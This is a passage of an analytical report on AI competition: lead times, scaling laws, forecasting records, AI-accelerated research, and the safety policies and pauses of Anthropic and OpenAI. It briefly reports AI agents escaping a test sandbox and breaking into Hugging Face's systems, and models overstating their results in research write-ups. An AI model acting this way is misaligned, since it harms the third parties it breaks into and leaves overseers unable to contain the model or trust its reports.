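The median lead of 13 weeks would cover one 12-week stop, with a week to spare. A developer does not regain the time lost in one stop before the next, so stopping for 12 weeks for every new model would use up even a one-year lead during the fifth stop. The lead does not shrink if the rival stops for the same work.

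Which lead a developer gives up depends on the precaution it takes. If it tests a finished model for longer before release, it loses time in the public rankings and may lose customers, but it can train the next model meanwhile. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it and still ranked first for almost a year after the release. If a developer halts training, it gives up its lead in unreleased models, which may be much longer or shorter than its public lead. Extra computing power can help it recover some of the lost time, and revenue from loyal customers can fund the wait.

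### Hidden models and close rivals

Rankings of released models can make a cautious company look weaker than it is. On April 22, 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 2.6 points behind OpenAI's, or about ten weeks at the recent rate. If the two indexes use the same scale, Mythos Preview would have put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI's best public model. Epoch AI's data includes an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the model did not affect the July findings. Rankings misstate the length of a lead when one company holds its models back longer than the others. If all companies waited equally long, the rankings would show leads late but at the right length.

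Release dates can make catching up look faster than it is. OpenAI regained first place from Google after 22 days in April 2025 and after 23 days that December. Three weeks is too short to develop and train a leading model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been well advanced with the models it released. In December 2024, it had already announced o3, the model that overtook Google in April. Korinek and Vipra noticed a similar pattern on LMSYS in 2024, where OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after losing the top position.

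A short lead might make rivals easier to coordinate. A company a year behind has a strong reason to reject any agreement that locks in the current ranking, while the leader may see no need for one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place and that Google was closer to the lead than it had been since February. If all three had stopped at once then, none would have given up much of an advantage.

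But a small lead can also make each company more anxious and, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, less careful, because it would lose first place after even a brief delay. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the companies can monitor each other and how much they think they would lose by temporarily coming second.

So far, coming second has not ruined a company. Anthropic did not hold the ECI record at any point from September 2024 to June 2026, yet by August 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI. However, Cloutier and colleagues attribute Anthropic's growth to programming and agent work, where it may have been ahead even while it trailed on the overall index. A company could also accept second place more easily if it expected to catch up. If AI did enough of the research for leads to grow by themselves, rivals would have much more reason to refuse any delay.

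## What could be predicted and what could not

A developer deciding whether to wait, or a government deciding whether to make it wait, has to guess what the developer's next model will be able to do. Researchers have tried to forecast how accurately new models will predict text, how they will score on benchmarks, which useful or dangerous abilities they will have, and when. By 2022 developers could forecast a model's error in predicting text very closely. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, particular abilities harder still, and dates hardest of all.

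### Training error

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, and one that typically gives the correct fragment a 14% chance has a loss of about 2.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes at OpenAI and found that loss falls along a simple curve as training compute C increases:

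L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% from any starting point on the curve. Similar formulas relate loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The formula can't hold forever, because it would take the loss to zero and some of what people write is unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

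L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of

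1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937.

Suppose DeepMind had used ten times the compute and divided the increase equally, so that parameters and data each grew 3.16-fold. The loss would be

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.865.

A tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 3.7%, which raises the typical probability of the correct fragment from 14.4% to 15.5%. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers need about 17 months to increase training compute that much. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the larger model would be able to do anything new.

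Researchers at first misjudged how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Their model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size, with about the same compute. By their formula, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with roughly 40% of the compute it used. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the formula by refitting it to the data. With their coefficients, the tenfold increase above lowers the loss by 2.7% instead of 3.7%.

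These errors are small by the standards of most forecasting. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful prediction. Soon after the training run began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was almost exactly right. But such formulas cover only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from later stages, such as training models to reason.

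### From error to benchmark scores

OpenAI also tried to predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a programming test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

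Other benchmarks are less regular. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used small models to predict the scores of models with ten times their training compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score across BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for single tasks. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out in the average.

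Some trends have reversed. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when the outcome went the other way. Models had been getting worse at this as they got larger. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly, although extrapolating the trend would have suggested it would do even worse than earlier models.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

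*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model did better than guessing until Google trained one with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

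Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. If a task counts as solved only when every part of the answer is right, and errors are independent, a model with accuracy p on each part has a p^k chance of solving a task with k parts.

| Accuracy on each fragment | Whole answer right, 5 fragments | Whole answer right, 20 fragments |
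|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model's accuracy on each part of an answer can improve steadily while its rate of getting the whole answer right stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for near misses. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

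This convincingly explains many of the published jumps, but it is only modestly reassuring about dangerous abilities. An intruder who needs 20 steps to break into a network gains nothing by completing 19, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one here and the jump is real. The argument is still useful for predicting the jump. A developer that measured accuracy on each step, and knew how many steps the attack needed, could calculate when success would become likely. If it recorded only completed attacks, it would see almost no sign of progress until late.

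Later research suggests that scoring rules are not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes began to beat chance on several benchmarks at about the same loss, and that the threshold remained under smoother scoring rules. This links ability to loss, the quantity developers predict best, but the researchers found the thresholds by looking at models that had already crossed them.

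In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict the scale at which models would gain an ability. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the shift to estimate the scale at which it would appear without the extra training. In some cases they could predict this for models with up to four times the compute. At fivefold growth in compute a year, that is about ten months' warning.

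A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training. Google's PaLM solved 17.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when asked for answers directly. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed it a few examples with the working written out, and it solved 56.9%. No forecast based on training compute could have included this 39-point gain, because both results came from the same trained model.

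Progress on tasks with checkable answers is also a poor guide to work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the same update, time horizons were still growing exponentially. A good choice of research direction is hard to reward in training because the result may take months to arrive.

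### The record of dated forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI benchmarks. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the results. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students on which the record was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected models to pass 50% in 2025, but Google's Minerva did so in June 2022.

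The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. It asked them when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6% probability that this would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

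By 2025 forecasters had adjusted, sometimes too far. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate its own research and surpass humans during 2027. That was their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026, and they raised this to about 75% in July. *AI 2027* and a separate survey of forecasters about 2025, which they also cite, both predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults.

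| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Progress was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's tournament) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster |
| MMLU, June 2022 (same) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Faster |
| Resisting doctored images, June 2022 (same) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slower |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3–8.6% chance | Happened | Faster |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Slower |
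| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (2025 survey) | 88% | 81% | Slower |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly faster |

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Up to about 2023, they mostly underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. AI researchers also came to expect faster progress. AI Impacts asked them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecasts from 2025 were too fast on some benchmarks but too low on revenue. The 2025 survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

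This record has some selection bias because people tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks that current models fail, and developers then work on those benchmarks. That might explain part of the underestimation before 2023. Two of *AI 2027*'s own authors graded its predictions, and the results depend on how they combine them. In the February analysis, a simple average over individual predictions gave 75%, while averages over categories gave 58–66%.

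### Time horizons as a forecasting tool

Forecasts of when AI could automate programming now rely mainly on METR's time horizon. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with some sign of faster growth since 2024. In January 2026, it added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of the new figures, estimated that the horizon had recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

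In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about 5 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On the long-run trend, the increase from Opus 4.5 should have taken eight or nine months, but it took two and a half. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is hard to say how far off the prediction finally was.

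The uncertainty matters because small differences produce very different dates. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, in spring 2028 if the length doubles every seven months, and in May 2027 if it doubles every four. Uncertainty in the 12-hour measurement is just as much of a problem. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even with the doubling time fixed at four months, those limits give dates from July 2026 to October 2027.

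A forecaster must then decide what time horizon would be enough to automate a job. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading developer would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of this change came from faster measured growth in time horizons. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon necessarily corresponds to full automation. They had also begun to use revenue and reported gains in programmers' speed.

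According to Naam, the gap between extrapolated horizons and those estimated from OpenAI's research tasks also widened between June and October. Extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he estimates from OpenAI's data. The figures differ partly because the first is for the best models available and the second is for those OpenAI's staff were using. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the second figure.

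### AI that speeds up AI research

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. Under recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and progress could stop following these trends altogether.

In spring 2026 most careful outside estimates of this effect were small. Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but there was good reason to discount this. In an experiment in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Todd calculated that overall progress was only about 1.2 times as fast,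 because research also needs computing power.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was therefore a surprise to many forecasters. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

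| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

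The weakest point is the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are also consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on internal models and on evidence redacted by Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after the assessment, adds some public support, since its ECI score was perhaps four or five months ahead of the earlier trend line for reasoning models.

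If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Better methods are only one source of progress, and the other is more training compute. Suppose that methods supply a share s of progress, compute growth stays the same, and total progress becomes x times as fast. Methods must then improve

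1 + (x − 1) / s

times as fast as before. With x = 2 and s = ½, that is three times. Discovering better methods in turn requires both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra compute takes 3² = 9 times the labor. Cotra adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

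That agreement is weaker than it looks, because staff have overestimated before and the calculation magnifies any error in x. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, x is 1.72 and the required labor is 6 times the old amount. With the same share, the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 2.7 times the old amount. The range from 2.7 to 10 times includes both the effect of a very useful tool and a change that no company could have matched by hiring.

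OpenAI publishes more about the work itself. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to The Rundown AI, earlier figures running to August showed that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

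Other figures from OpenAI mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day a human worked. Epoch AI found that researchers' spending on coding agents, at list prices, was doubling about once a month. This suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but the agents' output can include a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

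*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested the most creative part of AI R&D by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent such a method.

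These findings can all be true. A researcher who no longer has to write most of the code or watch training runs overnight can test many more ideas, even if every good idea is still the researcher's own. That could double the pace at one company even if models working alone fail to invent a method. The researcher's judgment would then limit progress, and forecasters now disagree about how long that will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation, but only moderately towards expecting an explosive acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of compute for experiments might still slow progress.

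Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts the most. They interpreted METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, then underestimated it in 2026. All of them now expected AI systems to surpass the best human researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

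### Caution, or thresholds set in advance

People who want to pause or slow AI development often cite these surprises. The 2023 open letter objected to "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". If nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, the developer discovers a dangerous one only after training the model, when its staff may already be using it. The evidence on individual abilities supports this argument better than the evidence on loss does.

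Unpredictability doesn't determine how long a pause should last, though. A pause would make the next training run more predictable only if researchers used the time to improve their forecasts. Halting training also wouldn't prevent every surprise, because people can find new abilities in existing models, as they did with PaLM. Some supporters of a pause also rely on predictions. Lifland and colleagues call for one because they expect the critical stage in 2027.

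The alternative is to agree on thresholds in advance. The developer continues building models, tests them regularly, and commits to stronger precautions or a halt if a test shows a specified ability. Nobody has to forecast when the ability will appear, but the test must detect it before it does serious harm. Smooth trends make early detection more likely.

Anthropic's policy includes such a threshold for AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its November filing to investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's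 models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Anthropic had set a number in advance, but people with much of the same evidence still disagreed about whether it had been reached. The answer depends on which earlier period is the baseline, whose models count, and how much of the acceleration AI caused. Routine tests may not settle such questions either. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's internal test of automated research has a model improve another model on ordinary processors, and OpenAI's uses a single graphics chip for less than a day.

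A threshold therefore needs a margin. If time horizons double every four months and a developer tests every six months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold between tests. For Opus 4.6 alone, the upper end of the confidence interval was 12 times the lower end. To be reasonably sure of stopping before a dangerous level, a developer would have to set its threshold several times lower, and at recent growth rates it would reach that threshold about a year earlier.

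## What competition did to developers' caution

Setting a threshold in advance helps only if the developer acts when a model crosses it, and that is hardest when a rival is a few weeks behind. People in the industry disagree about whether competition has made developers less careful or more careful.

In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to cut theirs, and all of them end up less careful than any of them wanted to be. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that developers may sacrifice safety in this way to get the next product out. OpenAI raises the same concern in its charter, about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and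 to help it instead, though OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the opposite process a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes it as leading by example and letting "market-like forces" push other companies to do the same. Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract staff, and Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

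Both processes can happen at once, since a company can copy its rival's written policy while rushing its own tests. If a developer weakened a precaution soon after a rival gained ground, and had no reason to apart from competition, that would be evidence of a race to the bottom. If it adopted a burdensome precaution because a rival had done so, before any law required it, that would be evidence of a race to the top. Many changes have other explanations, since developers also drop precautions that are burdensome and achieve little, and add new ones after an accident or a worrying test.

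### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models for dangers, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

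The timing fits the sources' explanation. Google had taken first place on the ECI in late March, and OpenAI took it back with o3 within a week of the newspaper's report. But OpenAI was also releasing models far more often than when it released GPT-4, so each model differed less from the one before and probably had fewer unexpected behaviors.

A shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company and several outside groups, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours over a period of weeks attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. More testers can make up for a tight schedule, except where a danger emerges only after people have used a model for a long time. Competition probably did shorten testing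 at OpenAI in 2025, but the reports don't establish how much less testers found as a result.

### Safety policies and their exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy links each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment to a concrete framework". OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Laws in California, New York and the European Union had also drawn on these frameworks by then.

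This is the best evidence for a race to the top, and Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success. However, governments were also pushing developers to adopt safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. Anthropic gave the others something to copy, but many of them might have written a policy anyway.

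The policies also came to include exceptions that applied when a rival was careless. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two companies with this clause couldn't lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, because each promises to stay more protective than the other, but a reckless third company could lead both to weaken theirs.

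Anthropic had added a similar exception six months earlier. The table shows how the company's policy treated pausing in its 2023 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The information on the two earlier exceptions for rivals comes from Williams and Freund.

| Period | Pausing | Less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" |
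| From October 2024 | Anthropic commits "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| From February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions | Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

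Anthropic told Business Insider that the 2026 change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

But Anthropic also gave reasons that would apply to a company with no rivals. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, while laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The highest security level described by the research institute RAND was "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company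 without rivals, though, could have waited until it solved these problems.

Anthropic also weakened its promise in response to a danger that, by its own account, had not yet occurred. It warns in the policy that if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Expecting rivals to be careless was enough for Anthropic to change course, as in models of a race where each side speeds up because it thinks the other will.

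Dropping the promise to pause had little immediate effect. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. They also see an advantage in the change, because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold. Admitting it would have been enormously expensive. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on the revision. He reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

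The new policy's conditions matter more for a future race. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or dramatically speed up the work of a large team of top researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

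Neither promise covers the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic may also rarely have the evidence that the promise about leads requires, because leads are usually short and rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

### When developers held back

Written policies are only a rough guide to what a company will do. The table lists the main cases since 2022 of a leading developer holding back a model or stopping some of its training, including one forced by the US government.

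| What stopped | How long | What a rival did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | 9 to 12 months | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 9 weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a more limited model | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by US order, June 2026 | 19 days | No rival overtook Fable 5 on the ECI |
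| Some of OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic stayed first on the ECI until at least mid-August |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled; a successor came 2 to 7 weeks after the planned date | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the spring of 2022. It said the following year that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it generally tried to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals' progress therefore helps explain the release, but the earlier delay may not have been due to caution alone, since Anthropic was then a young research company with no product and might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

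The delay may have been very expensive for Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and was still the market leader at the end of 2023, though nobody can know whether an early Claude would have been as popular. Anthropic eventually recovered. The benefit to everyone else was small, because Anthropic's restraint postponed the commercial boom by a few months at most.

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic gave access only to selected users because of fears about hacking. A changed view of the risk explains the limited release well, though a shortage of chips could also have made it attractive. Releasing Mythos Preview immediately might have put Anthropic in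 first place, but only for the two weeks or so before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

### The US order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models stayed available.

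Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Access returned on July 1, according to the legal site Lawfare.

Competition didn't cause this delay, so it is useful for judging how much a delay hurts a developer. A company that holds back voluntarily can choose a convenient moment, but this order came three days after Fable 5's public launch, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Fable 5 was still first on the ECI in mid-August, and by then Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, Lawfare reports,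 so Anthropic's closest rival was not entirely free to take advantage of the delay. Customers might have been less patient if they had expected the models to be gone for a year.

### OpenAI's partial halt

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of several others. The breach surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one after checking that each was safe.

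A second problem followed within weeks. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, that would mean Astra could attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

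OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end.

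OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost $4–15 million, less than three hours' worth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The pause would have wasted about $1 billion if half of OpenAI's computing budget went to research, as in 2025, and all the research computing stood idle for two weeks. The real figure must have been much lower, because most research went on.

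OpenAI also kept its position despite the halt. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, no more than six weeks after announcing that Astra's abilities might be critical, and the model ranked first on the ECI.

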